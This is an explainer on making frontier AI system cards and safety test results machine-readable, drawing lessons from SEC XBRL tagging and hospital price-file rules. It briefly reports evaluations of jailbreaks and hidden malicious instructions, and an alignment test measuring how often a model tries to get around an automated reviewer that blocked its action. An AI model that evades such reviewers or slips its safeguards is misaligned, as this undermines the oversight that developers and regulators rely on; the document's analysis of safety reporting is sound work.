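# Searchable and machine-readable formats for AI safety reports, system cards and audit records

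## What the safety documents are and what machine-readable means

When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind releases a major AI model, it publishes an account of what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for and why it judged the release acceptable. Policy writers call companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability frontier developers, and US state laws set the threshold by the amount of computation used in training. Most of what these companies publish about safety is prose, in PDF files or web pages designed for a person to read from start to finish. A regulator who wants to know how ten models scored on one test has to find ten passages and copy out the numbers. Developers could instead deliver the same facts as data, in named fields that software can sort and compare. Whether that is worth requiring depends on what the documents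 contain and what "machine-readable" means.

### The documents around a release

Six kinds of document turn up around a release.

| Document | What it holds | Who writes it | Who reads it | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model: its uses, test results and limits | Whoever releases the model | People choosing a model or building on it | Short web page or PDF |
| System card | Capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and the decision to deploy | The developer | Researchers, policymakers, journalists, customers | Long PDF, sometimes a web page |
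| Safety framework | The standing policy for assessing and limiting severe risks | The developer | Regulators, researchers, the developer's own staff | Prose policy, revised from time to time |
| Transparency report | What a law requires the developer to publish at release | The developer | Regulators and the public | Prose on the developer's website |
| Evaluation log | One test run: settings, prompts, outputs and scores | Testing software, run by the developer or an outside tester | Testing staff, seldom outsiders | Data file |
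| Audit record | What an independent assessor examined, found and concluded, with the evidence | The assessor | The developer, sometimes a regulator | Prose report with working papers |

The system card has the most varied readers. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, lists users looking for limits, safety researchers comparing test methods, journalists who need something to cite and business customers who want assurance. One text has to serve them all. Samadi also points out that the developer controls the document describing its own product.

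A system card rarely makes full sense on its own. According to Samadi, OpenAI's card for its model GPT-4o rated the risk as low or medium in every category the company tracked. The rating mattered because OpenAI's safety framework of the time, the Preparedness Framework, barred the release of any model that still rated high after safeguards. A reader therefore needs the right versions of both documents. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 is also hard to catalogue because it covers two models with different safety levels. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard and Claude Sonnet 4 under the less strict ASL-2, so a single safety level for the card would be wrong for one of them.

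Unlike the other documents, the evaluation log usually starts as data. Testing software writes each setting and score into a labelled field. Staff then copy some of the scores into sentences or charts, without the labels. For test results, at least, structured filing would often mean keeping labelled data the developer already had.

The model card is the oldest of the public documents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for any trained model, after researchers had shown that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Their template has nine sections, from model details and intended use to caveats, and was meant partly to help people compare candidate models. It includes the model's version so that readers can match known bugs to the right version. But the sections were suggestions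 that each writer could tailor, so two cards that follow the template may not contain comparable facts.

System cards originated at Meta in February 2022. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed them in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* as an overview of how a whole system's components interact, since a product may combine many models. A day later, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced the idea to the public, with Instagram's feed ranking as an early example. OpenAI then used the name for its safety report on GPT-4, and Anthropic uses it in the same sense. Meta has kept the older meaning in its *System cards*, a set of guides that explain its products to users. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind often publishes much the same safety content under the title "model card". Searching document titles for "system card"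 will therefore miss some safety reports and return pages about how Instagram orders its posts.

### Searchable, structured, machine-readable

A document is searchable if software can find a word or phrase in it. It is structured if its information is in named fields instead of running prose. It is machine-readable if the structure lets software extract each fact without losing its meaning. People often use these terms interchangeably, but a filing rule written that way will result in files in the wrong format.

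A text PDF of a system card is searchable but has almost no structure that software can use. US law lists both properties. A 2011 act quoted by StratML, a project for marking up strategic plans, requires federal agencies to publish their plans in "searchable, machine-readable formats". Data can also be structured without containing searchable text. The Congressional Research Service report *Data.gov* says the White House budget office interprets the legal term "data asset" as requiring data to be structured and logically grouped, with columns and rows and a database of digital images as examples of structure. Each image in such a database can have a catalogue number and a date even if a search engine can't read the words inside the picture.

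Tables cause the most confusion. A table in a PDF looks structured and is easy for a person to read, but a program has difficulty matching each number to its row. The same table in a spreadsheet is machine-readable. *Machine readable*, a glossary entry on the Croatian freedom-of-information site Imamo pravo znati, uses this example to distinguish digital from machine-readable.

The *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2019) added a definition of machine-readable data to title 44 of the United States Code, at section 3502(18), and a copy of the Code checked in October 2025 has the same wording. Data are machine-readable when a computer can easily process them "without human intervention" and "no semantic meaning is lost". The second condition is harder to meet. A spreadsheet cell that holds the number 45 under the heading "score" is easy to process, but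 if nobody recorded whether 45 is a percentage or a count of tasks, its meaning is lost. Such explanations belong in the metadata, which the next paragraph of the section defines as structural or descriptive information about data, such as source, accuracy, provenance and method of collection.

The Open Data Directive (European Union, 2019) defines a machine-readable format in Article 2(13) as one whose structure lets software "easily" find and pull out particular data, down to single statements of fact and the way each one is built up. Recital 35, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that the format may be open or proprietary, but that a file does not qualify if software cannot easily extract its data.

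Because the European wording includes individual statements of fact, a file's format alone should not make it machine-readable. Lists of machine-readable formats usually include JSON, a common text format for labelled data. But a developer could paste a 200-page system card into one JSON field called "text". Any program could open the file, and software could identify the card in it but could not pick out a single test result, so the filing should fail under the European wording.

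Both definitions depend on the word "easily", which is harder to apply now that language models can read prose. If a model can extract a score from a PDF, the PDF may count as machine-readable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, offer some evidence from a related task, turning research papers into cards with fixed fields. They first used a specialised text-recognition model to get usable text from the PDFs, then tested five models on matching passages to the fields they belonged in, using 276 judgements on which human annotators had agreed unanimously. The best model's top-ranked match was correct 63.5% of the time. All five were fairly small, and larger ones would presumably do better. Even so, a program that guesses where a fact belongs, and needs a person to check the guess, does not meet the American condition.

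Neither definition currently binds frontier developers. Congress's definition covers federal agencies' data, and the directive covers documents of public bodies, some public undertakings and publicly funded research. Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, would repeal the directive and move its definition unchanged into the Data Act. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, member states have agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position.

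### One test result in five formats

Suppose the system card for an invented model contains this sentence: "Heron 2 solved 18 of the 40 tasks in our network-intrusion test, up from 11 for Heron 1."

A scanned image stores the sentence as light and dark dots rather than as text. A person can still read it and type out a quotation, but a search for "Heron" across a thousand scanned pages finds nothing until somebody runs text recognition and checks for errors.

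With text PDFs, a reader can find every mention of Heron 2 in one query, whether in a single card or in all the cards the company has published, and copy the sentence without retyping it. But the search matches letters, so a query for "cyberattack" will miss this result because the card uses "network-intrusion". The file also doesn't mark 18 as a score or 40 as a total.

On a web page with headings, the sentence sits under "Cybersecurity", so a person looking for cyberattacks can find it by topic and link straight to that section. A program can also collect the cybersecurity sections of twenty cards for comparison, if the developers used similar headings. *Machine-readable data*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes a passage explaining that this works because web markup labels the parts of a document, which lets computers gather them into outlines and tables of contents. However, a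 publisher can change the text of a web page without changing its link, a risk that PDFs mostly avoid. Samadi raises this concern about OpenAI's move from static PDFs to a web hub, which makes the cards easier to navigate but leaves open how readers will cite or recover earlier claims.

In a spreadsheet table, the numbers come loose from the sentence.

| Model | Test | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
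| Heron 2 | Network intrusion | 40 | 18 |
| Heron 1 | Network intrusion | 40 | 11 |

Software can now calculate that the success rate went from 27.5% to 45%, sort models by score and redraw the chart when a new model is added. Whoever fills in the last row also has to find out whether Heron 1 faced the same 40 tasks, which the original sentence never stated. No shared standard defines the table's columns, so a rival's "Solved" column might count a task after one success in ten tries, while this one allows a single try.

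A record with a schema and identifiers deals with that problem. A schema is a published list of fields that defines each field and the values it may take. An identifier is a fixed code that names one model version, test or document wherever it appears. The record for Heron 2 might look like this, with the schema's definitions on the right.

| Field | Value | Definition in the schema |
|---|---|---|
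| result_id | HR-0031 | Code for this result, never reused |
| model_id | heron-2-0504 | Code for the exact version tested, not the product name |
| test_id | netint-1.2 | Code for the test and its edition |
| tasks_attempted | 40 | Whole number |
| tasks_solved | 18 | Whole number; a task counts if any permitted try succeeds |
| tries_per_task | 1 | Whole number |
| safeguards | off | "on", "off" or "partial" |
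| log_id | LG-7719 | Code for the evaluation log behind the result |
| published | 2026-06-02 | Date of first publication |
| replaces | none | Code for any earlier result that this one corrects |

A reader can now search every developer's filings at once, for instance for models that scored above 40% on edition 1.2 of this test with safeguards off and one try per task. The search excludes results that look similar but were produced under different conditions. If the company later corrects the score, the new record names the old one in its "replaces" field, and a program can flag every analysis that relied on the old record. An auditor can request the log by its ID, LG-7719. The last two fields are metadata, and several of the others hold facts missing from the original sentence: which version of Heron 2 the company tested, how many tries it allowed, and whether the safeguards were running.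 If a schema requires these fields, readers can see when a developer has left one blank.

None of this guarantees that the number is correct. Software can reject a record with 41 tasks solved out of 40, but it can't detect that the real score was 23, or that the testers gave the model poor tools and so underestimated what it can do. Samadi warns that tables in system cards can look more decisive than the methods behind them allow, and a well-formatted record can mislead in the same way.

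Filled-in fields don't guarantee quality either. Zhang and colleagues score the completeness of a machine-written card as the share of fields filled in a reference card that are also filled in the machine-written one. A field counts whether its content is right or wrong, so they had to judge quality separately. Across the systems they tested, they found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. They also compared drafts by three different models and found close agreement on fields such as ethical considerations. They concluded that the models agreed mostly because the sources gave them so little to write about.

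## What readers can and cannot do with today's safety reports

In 2018 Mitchell and colleagues thought a page or two would be enough for a model card. Frontier developers now publish book-length cards, and Anthropic's nearly doubled in length in under a year. The Claude 4 card had 124 pages, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi 2026), which compares eight release documents from four developers. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, put that model's card at 150 pages. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, published in February 2026, had 212 pages (ypyl 2026, *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*), and the Claude Opus 4.7 card, published in April, had 232 (All Things How, *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*).

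OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a single web page of about 250,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, with at least 30 numbered tables, 66 numbered figures and headings nested five deep. OpenAI used to write less, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found its GPT-5.5 card stingy next to Anthropic's "giant doorstops". OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, and a week later added another on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Readers who want the safety results for GPT-6 Sol therefore have to know to look in the Astra card.

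Google DeepMind splits its safety reporting across several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, Samadi read a short model card, a longer report under the company's Frontier Safety Framework and a supplement on test methods. Google states in the model card that Gemini 3 Pro reached none of its Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds it sets for severe risks. It defines those levels and explains the assessment in the framework report. Samadi accepts several documents if readers can easily find their way through them, but worries that people will share the short card without the evidence. Meta put everything about its model Muse Spark in one report, with scorecards, confidence intervals, appendices and a changelog. Samadi warns that so much material can make readers confident before they have understood its limits.

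System cards rely on one another as well as on safety frameworks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a PDF with an executive summary, Anthropic bases part of its argument on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against what people intend, as very low. Opus 5 is no more capable overall, and Anthropic found no new concerning alignment properties in it. Readers also need the Fable 5 card to check this argument. Anthropic publishes a separate risk report too, expected every three to six months, and says there that its system cards analyse only some dimensions of risk.

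### Were the safeguards on?

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether each model's safeguards were on or off when the developer tested its ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A test with safeguards off measures what someone could get from the model after stealing it or tricking it past its restrictions (jailbreaking it), while a test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that either result alone can be misleading.

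Testing a model with its safeguards "off" can mean more than one thing. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and they also run separate software, often a set of classifiers, that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous output. Testers can switch off the classifiers but leave the trained refusals in place, or they can use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks those refusals.

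Meta's report gives the clearest answer. According to Samadi, Meta found that Muse Spark's chemistry and biology capability probably reached Meta's high-risk category before safeguards were added, and judged the remaining risk acceptable with them in place. Readers can therefore distinguish what the model can do from what Meta thinks the product will allow, although Meta's judgement about the product depends on how well it tested the safeguards.

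For GPT-6 Astra, the answer is in at least eight places.

| Section of the card | What the testers examined | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Replies to difficult prompts | System-level safeguards off |
| 5.1 | Jailbreaks aimed at the model itself | Production safeguards off |
| 5.2 | Hidden malicious instructions, in tests with the company Gray Swan | On |
| 8.2.3 | Cheating on very hard hacking tasks | Cyber safeguards off |
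| 10.1.1 | Biology capability, by OpenAI | Trained refusals on, with adjusted scores; a helpful-only version for some tests |
| 10.1.1.4 | Biology capability, by the nonprofit SecureBio | Production classifiers off |
| 10.1.2 | Hacking capability | OpenAI doesn't say |
| 10.2.4 | Attempts to defeat the safeguards | On |

The gap is in the cybersecurity row, which matters most because cybersecurity is the area in which OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In a later section, it reports that Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders, and 2.4% without it. The safeguards were presumably off for ExploitBench,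 since a model that turns down nearly all exploit work could hardly get full marks. But that is an inference from two distant passages about different tests, and it doesn't establish whether they were also off when Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges in testing by the outside security company Irregular.

Some scores are also hard to find. OpenAI writes that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a larger set of hacking tasks, but it gives the success rates only in a chart. A reader can find the passage by searching for "ExploitGym" but still has to estimate the success rates from the height of a line.

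OpenAI's card for Astra gives two scores for the same biology test, which has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal or evasive safe answer as correct, cautiously assuming that the model could have answered whatever it declined, and the score rose to 90%. Those percentages fit 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it corrects its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. A journalist could accurately quote either 63% or 90% from the card, but only the second figure is above the threshold.

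Anthropic (2026) published one card for two configurations of a single model: Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5. Readers can't interpret a score well without knowing which configuration produced it. In the summary of the card for their successors, Anthropic jointly describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it has released, then compares only Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5.

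The safeguards on Fable 5 also changed, so Anthropic revised the card to describe a new version of its safeguards on AI development work, including one that hands requests over to an Opus model. It also deleted a footnote about models with the earlier version. A field that said only "safeguards: on" would have been true both before and after the change, even though the products differed. The revisions are easy to read in Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, a web-text version of the card posted by someone outside the company.

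Readers often can't look up test results for Gemini 3 Pro. According to thezvi, Google named many tests and said it had learned a lot from them, but left out the results. Anthropic did the same in several places in its 150-page report on Opus 4.5, so even long reports can omit results.

FAR.AI found similar problems in leading developers' safety disclosures. Companies rarely evaluated a model both before and after adding safeguards, their methods followed no common standard, and they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. FAR.AI recommends that the law require developers to disclose both sets of results to approved government bodies. Meta's report and the biology section of OpenAI's card now include results from before and after safeguards were added. Developers count refusals in different ways, though, which suggests that the lack of a common standard will take longer to fix.

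Developers also differ in how much context they give with a score. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google on how models compare and on contamination, which happens when a model has seen test material during training. OpenAI does warn in the Astra card that contamination may have inflated its ExploitBench results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead attacked through a different published flaw that it recalled from memory. The warning comes after the chart, so anyone who copies "100%" into a table has to copy the warning separately.

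### Corrections after release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all keep changelogs in their reports. Many entries are trivial, such as a repaired link or a standardised footnote, but others change what a result means. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced a chart of scores on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark, because the chart showed results from the public test set. It also corrected its account of which puzzles it had used in training. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic changed the stated token budget for one test from a million to unlimited (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, it admitted that it had described a change in grading that it had not yet made when it ran the tests.

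Logging a correction inside a document helps only people who have the latest copy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 is online at three or more addresses, and every copy has the same "February 2026" cover. The earliest copy from Anthropic has no changelog, a later one from Anthropic lists changes up to 10 February, and the latest of the three lists changes up to 17 February. Between the first and second copies, one benchmark score changed trivially, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Anthropic also added the word "frontier" to a sentence about which future models a commitment covers, to match the original promise. A lawyer working from the earliest copy would hold Anthropic to a broader commitment than it had made.

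Missing a correction can also spoil a comparison between models. In the executive summary of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic first gave the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June it changed this to "very low" to match the body of the report. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", explaining that recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. Anybody who had copied the uncorrected summary would have "low" for both generations and miss the increase.

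OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card in its first month. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It replaced the old scores in the table, so readers can't see how large the error was. On the same day it updated some of its alignment tests and put the new results in the appendix. One of those tests measures how often a model tries to get around an automated reviewer that has just blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs according to the main text and 7.3% according to the appendix. OpenAI explains that it used a slightly updated version of the test, but both versions have nearly the same name. A code for each version, like the invented "netint-1.2" in the Heron record, would help readers tell the results apart.

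Outsiders have tried to track revisions automatically. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that watches companies' published terms for changes, reported an update to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card on 2 September and another a week later. Both times, OpenAI had changed only the links to other articles shown with the card. ConductAtlas graded both updates as low impact, but a subscriber still received two alerts when no safety information had changed.

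### Whether language models make structure unnecessary

These problems may seem temporary, because a current language model can process a 200-page report, match "network intrusion" with "cyberattack", and list every passage that mentions safeguards. If a regulator can ask a model about Astra, requiring OpenAI to fill in fields may seem unnecessary.

The objection is largely right about finding passages. Software can now do much of the work behind the table of Astra's safeguards. Extracting facts for a record that other people will rely on is harder, and the best recent evidence comes from much shorter documents. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, August 2026) reported two experiments on 48 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

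In one experiment, researchers had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, rearrange existing cards to fit a standard template. They instructed it to move all information to the right section, add nothing, and write "Not available" where the card had no relevant information. To check the results, they broke each original into a list of single facts, 69 in the median card, and corrected the lists by hand. The median rearranged card was missing 4.5% of its facts, or about three out of 69. Only 1.9% of the sections and subsections contained misplaced text, and the model rarely made anything up.

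The other experiment was closer to what a regulator would need. Toma and colleagues withheld the original cards and had a language model write new ones from the papers and technical files that came with each model. Of the 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the other 22 typically had one inaccurate section. The papers made the most difference to quality, and configuration files made very little.

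Those results could be good enough for someone choosing a model for a project. But a regulator would have 22 faulty records out of 48, and a person would have to check them all to find the faulty ones. The sample was also relatively easy. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular models on the site, dropped any card with fewer than 1,000 words of description, and kept only cards that covered a single model. A system card can be many times longer and can cover two configurations, several editions of a test and a dozen comparison models. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking dates from January 2025 and is old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models would very probably lose fewer facts in the rearranging task, and they might do well on long reports too.

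Better models can't recover facts that a developer never wrote down. For their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues assembled each reference card from a research paper, the model's code repository and its Hugging Face page, because papers often omit implementation details. They then gave the models under test only the paper, so even a model that read it perfectly would miss any details on the reference card that the paper left out.

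The Astra card has both problems. Software makes an extraction error if it reports the 63% without the 90%, or takes the 5% in the main text as the result of the updated test. The right information is in the card, and a more careful model would find it. But the card doesn't include the state of the safeguards during the hacking tests in section 10.1.2, or the HealthBench scores that OpenAI replaced, so no reader can extract them. Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI withholds the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because others may still be running unpatched versions, and it describes its safeguards section as a public summary of a fuller internal report, which a regulator could request.

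Missing facts can also lead to extraction errors. Toma and colleagues traced most of the mistakes in their generated cards to speculative reasoning and citations that didn't match the content. A model filling in a "safeguards" field for ExploitBench might well infer "off" from the 2.4% and the 100%, as above. That would probably be right, but in the database it would look the same as a value OpenAI had stated.

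A law could require developers to state the safeguard settings for every dangerous-capability test and still let them file a PDF. That would close the worst gap in the Astra card, which suggests that deciding which facts to require matters more than choosing a file format. But fields make such a rule easier to enforce. A blank field is obvious, whereas finding the same gap in prose means reading the whole section and then searching the rest of the report in case the answer is elsewhere. Fields also save readers work, because the developer knows the settings when it runs the test and can record them once. Otherwise, every reader has to work them out separately, and readers using different models may get different answers.

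A developer could still use a language model to draft the structured record from its own test files and reports, then have the staff who ran the tests correct it. An error rate like the one Toma and colleagues found would be much less of a problem in this case, because the staff could look up whatever the report had left out.

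## What structured filing has achieved in finance and health care

Two American regulators require thousands of organisations to file or publish structured data. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required public companies to label the figures in their accounts since 2009. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main public health insurance programmes, has required hospitals to publish their prices as data files since 2021. People have had time to count the errors in the data, measure the costs of the mandates and find out who uses the data, although hospitals and most public companies have little in common with OpenAI or Anthropic.

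### How a company tags a figure

The SEC's format is XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), which attaches a tag to each fact in a financial report. Suppose a company had revenue of $325 million in 2025. Its annual report, filed on Form 10-K, shows this as "325" in a table headed "in millions". To tag that number, an accountant finds the matching concept in a taxonomy, a published dictionary of accounting terms that serves as a schema. The accountant then records the number's company and currency, along with the details below.

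| Part of the tag | Value here | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Revenues | Choosing a concept with a different meaning |
| Period | Calendar year 2025 | Entering the wrong fiscal year |
| Scale | Millions | Dropping three zeros, so that revenue becomes $325,000 |
| Sign | Positive | Entering a gain as a loss |

If the taxonomy has no suitable concept, the company can create its own, called a custom tag. Software then checks the file against validation rules. One rule flags negative values for items that can't be negative. The company uploads the report to EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, which runs further checks. Anyone can download the data for free.

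At first, companies had to prepare a readable report and a separate tagged copy. In 2018 the SEC began moving them to Inline XBRL, which embeds the tags for the numbers in the readable report, so people and software can use the same document. A developer could tag a system card in the same way, which would let a regulator both read the prose and extract the data.

### What tagging did for investors and the regulator

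SEC staff conclude in their *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026) that tagging has made company reports cheaper to process and reduced insiders' advantage over other investors. One study they cite, by Jeong-Bon Kim, Bing Li and Zhenbin Liu, found that XBRL helped individual and foreign investors catch up with large domestic institutions. Hui Du and Kean Wu compared XBRL filings with those in the earlier format and found shorter reporting delays at larger companies but not at the smallest. They suggest that the larger companies had modernised their accounting systems.

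The staff also cite Elizabeth Blankespoor and colleagues as evidence against the claim about insiders, and Sandip Dhole and colleagues as evidence against the claim that tagging made companies' reports more comparable. Comparability would be the main purpose of an AI mandate, so it matters that, even in accounting, researchers disagree about whether tagging improves it.

The effects of tagging are hard to isolate because companies were not assigned to it at random. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, about 500 large companies started in 2009 and around 900 more a year later. Researchers can compare early starters with late ones, but the early starters were also bigger.

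The SEC's own use of the data is easier to trace. Its staff search tags across companies and track how a company's footnotes change between reports. They also analysed machine-readable data in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four public companies in October 2024, although the SEC doesn't explain what the data contributed.

Filing fees are the clearest success. Companies tag the numbers used to calculate the fee they owe, and in many cases EDGAR can recalculate it automatically. XBRL US (2026) reports that since 16 March 2026, EDGAR has suspended filings with wrong or incomplete fee data instead of issuing a warning. The check works because the filing contains all the numbers needed for the calculation.

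Tags also help language models read financial data. In a 2025 paper cited by the SEC staff, Marcelo Farr and colleagues found that models made almost no scale errors when they received the data in XBRL.

### Errors in the tags

Error rates look much higher when counted per filing than per fact. In the early count that CFO reported, an automated check found 18,695 mistakes among more than 1.6 million tagged facts. That is just over 1% of facts, but an average of five or six mistakes in each of about 3,400 filings. The data company Calcbench found wrong signs in about half of all filings and scale errors in 8% to 12%, according to *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors*.

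Shared validation rules seem to have reduced filing errors. XBRL US, the nonprofit that promotes the format in the United States, runs a committee that publishes checks for companies to use before they file. *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (XBRL US, 2016) reports that errors covered by the committee's first rules fell by 64% in a year, with a drop of 70% at the largest companies and 60% at smaller ones. But the committee was assessing its own rules without a comparison group, and some of the improvement may have come from companies getting more practice at filing. In about 2020, the committee still found at least one error in 34% of the most recent filings, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*.

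These mistakes may not do investors much harm. In a doctoral dissertation, Foshag (2025) used the committee's rules to identify annual reports with errors. He found no evidence that some investors knew more than others after those filings, or that share prices absorbed the information less efficiently. He thinks this is mainly because the errors seldom made the important accounting information much less precise, and less because investors ignored the tags. But share prices reflect many sources besides tags, while a regulator checking whether a model's safeguards were on during one test may have only one record, and an error there could reverse the answer.

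### Where the Financial Data Transparency Act stands

Congress passed the Financial Data Transparency Act in December 2022 to get financial regulators to use common data standards. The Act uses the definition of machine-readable in title 44 of the US Code. Nine agencies finalised joint standards in June 2026. The data experts interviewed for FedScoop's *After financial agencies’ ‘Herculean effort’ on joint data standards, the wait begins* welcomed the standards but expected implementation to take a long time.

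The standards include a common code for each legal entity, so every agency can identify a company the same way. According to XBRL US (2026), data formats must, as far as practicable, be fully searchable and machine-readable, with schemas that define what each item means. XBRL International's *US regulators establish joint data standards under the FDTA* explains that the agencies allow any open format that meets the criteria, rather than requiring a particular one, so they can adopt newer formats later.

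The joint rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but the SEC says it changes no reporting requirement until an agency takes further action. The agencies have two years to write their own rules, and none had proposed one when the filing-software company DataTracks reviewed their progress in *FDTA and the SEC* (2026). Nearly four years after Congress acted, the joint standards have apparently not changed what any company files. The SEC does, however, already require some machine-readable data in 43 of the 55 types of corporate filing that its staff reviewed.

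### Hospital price files

Hospitals had much less to build on. Many had treated the prices they negotiated with insurers as trade secrets. Under the CMS rule, each hospital must post a machine-readable file of everything it charges for, with billing codes and descriptions. The file must give five kinds of price:

- the list price
- the discounted price for patients who pay cash
- the price negotiated with each health plan
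- the lowest price negotiated with any plan
- the highest price negotiated with any plan

Hospitals must also publish prices for at least 300 services that people can schedule in advance, in a form patients can use. CMS hoped that insurers and employers would use the large files to bargain for lower prices, and that patients would shop around.

*Health Care Transparency* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, cites estimates by CMS officials that 27% of hospitals fully complied with the rule in February 2021 and 70% in November 2022. An audit by the health department's inspector general, published in November 2024, found a similar level of compliance. Of 100 sampled hospitals, 37 broke some part of the rule, according to National Law Review. Healthcare Dive reports that 34 failed on the machine-readable file and 14 on the prices for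 patients, so 11 failed on both. The inspector general partly blamed a lack of staff at CMS.

CMS reviewed 1,746 hospitals from 2021 to 2023 and took action against 1,287 of them, or 74%. That share overstates noncompliance among hospitals generally, because CMS chose which hospitals to review largely from complaints. About a third of the cases it had closed by May 2024 involved hospitals with no file. It fined only 14 hospitals, for a total of a little over $4 million.

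Even when hospitals posted their files, people struggled to use them. GAO interviewed 16 organisations, including insurers, employers' groups, researchers and data companies. They described files that were hard to find, password-protected or too large to download completely. Hospitals differed in how they arranged rows and columns, what they called the same health plan, and whether they quoted prices per day or for the whole stay. They sometimes left out billing codes. Some cells were blank or held "n/a", and a few knee replacements were priced at more than $1 million.

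Data companies cleaned up the files and sold usable versions. Even so, many of the organisations told GAO that the problems had prevented systematic, large-scale use. Some knew of insurers that had seen that rivals paid less and negotiated lower prices, but these were isolated cases. Patients rarely looked at the prices published for them.

On 1 July 2024, three and a half years after the rule began, CMS started requiring hospitals to use a standard template. It also told them to put a link labelled "Price Transparency" at the bottom of their home pages. New fields show whether a price is for inpatients or outpatients. Since January 2025, hospitals that set a price by formula have also had to add an estimated dollar amount. Foley & Lardner's *CT Hospital Price Transparency* (2025) explains that each file must also include the template version and the date the hospital last updated its prices.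 CMS provides a free online tool that checks a file's format.

GAO's interviews predate the template, so they can't show whether it made the files more useful. The organisations expected the template to help with layout and missing fields, but neither they nor CMS officials thought it would solve every problem. CMS has no power over how hospitals set prices, and a standard column doesn't make a daily rate comparable with the price of a whole stay.

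### Cost, box-ticking and fields that freeze too soon

In comments to CMS, the American Hospital Association complained that the current mix of price rules adds "excessive costs, confusion and workforce burden" to health care. Finance has better figures on cost. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants surveyed 1,032 smaller companies in 2018 and found a median cost of $2,500 a year for fully outsourcing their XBRL work. Small companies' costs had fallen by 45% between 2014 and 2017. XBRL US worked on that study, so its figures may be somewhat favorable to XBRL. Nasdaq surveyed 139 companies, many of them larger, and found a median cost of $7,500 for each quarterly report, or $22,500 for the three that a company files in a year. Both surveys predate Inline XBRL and some later tagging requirements.

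Estimates of staff time vary too. XBRL US surveyed 26 companies and estimated that each filing takes about 22 hours. SEC staff thought the sample might not be representative and kept their own estimate of 53 hours.

Even the highest of these figures would be trivial for a frontier developer. But thousands of companies share the cost of XBRL software and tagging services, while a few AI developers would have to pay for their own tools. The regulator also pays, because it has to write the taxonomy, build the filing system and maintain both. Cost is a more serious objection if the same duties apply to small developers or outside testers. A free form that produces the data file, like the one the SEC offers for filing fees, would help them.

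A bigger worry is that a hospital could pass CMS's checks with a full set of wrong prices. CMS checks whether hospitals have filled in the required fields, but it doesn't routinely check whether the prices are right or whether any are missing. Officials told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so and that the law didn't require it. By the time of GAO's report, CMS had never fined a hospital for inaccurate data. Since 2024 each hospital has had to affirm that its file is complete and accurate, but some of the organisations GAO interviewed considered this too weak a control.

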